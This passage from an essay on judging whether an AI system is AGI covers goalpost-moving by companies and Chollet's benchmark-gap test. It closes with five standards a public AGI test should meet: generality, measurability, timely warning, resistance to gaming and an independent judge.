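Companies can also lower the bar. A company that chooses its tasks after seeing its model's scores is evading a test just as much as the critic with the cake. Before GPT-5 came out, Altman told an audience, "I think it's great that the goalposts keep getting moved", because it made OpenAI work harder. That attitude is fine for a research team, but it would be terrible in someone judging whether a system is AGI.

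Chollet's test for AGI allows the benchmarks to change. In a remark that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, he says AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create benchmarks that are easy for humans but impossible for AI. Under this test, each new benchmark is a fair attempt to find a remaining gap. But nobody can prove that no gaps remain. Testers can only report how long they have looked without finding one, so they would need to agree in advance on how long is enough.

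### Five standards

A test that people want to rely on for public decisions should meet five standards:

1. **It tracks generality.** Narrow systems should fail and broadly capable ones should pass. Deep Blue shows why difficulty alone isn't enough.
2. **People can measure it.** Two competent teams should get about the same result from the same system, which requires them to agree on the tasks, the tools, the comparison group and the pass mark.
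3. **It gives warning in time.** A result is of little use for safety if it arrives after the danger. This may mean accepting some false alarms, or setting a lower threshold for precautions than for a declaration of AGI.
4. **It resists gaming.** Developers shouldn't be able to pass by training on the answers or choosing convenient tasks. Testers need fresh, unpublished tasks and rules that they fix before seeing the scores.
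5. **It has an independent judge.** The people who decide shouldn't gain from either verdict, and others should be able to check their work. Secret tasks make checking harder, but an outside body could hide them from developers and still show them to auditors.
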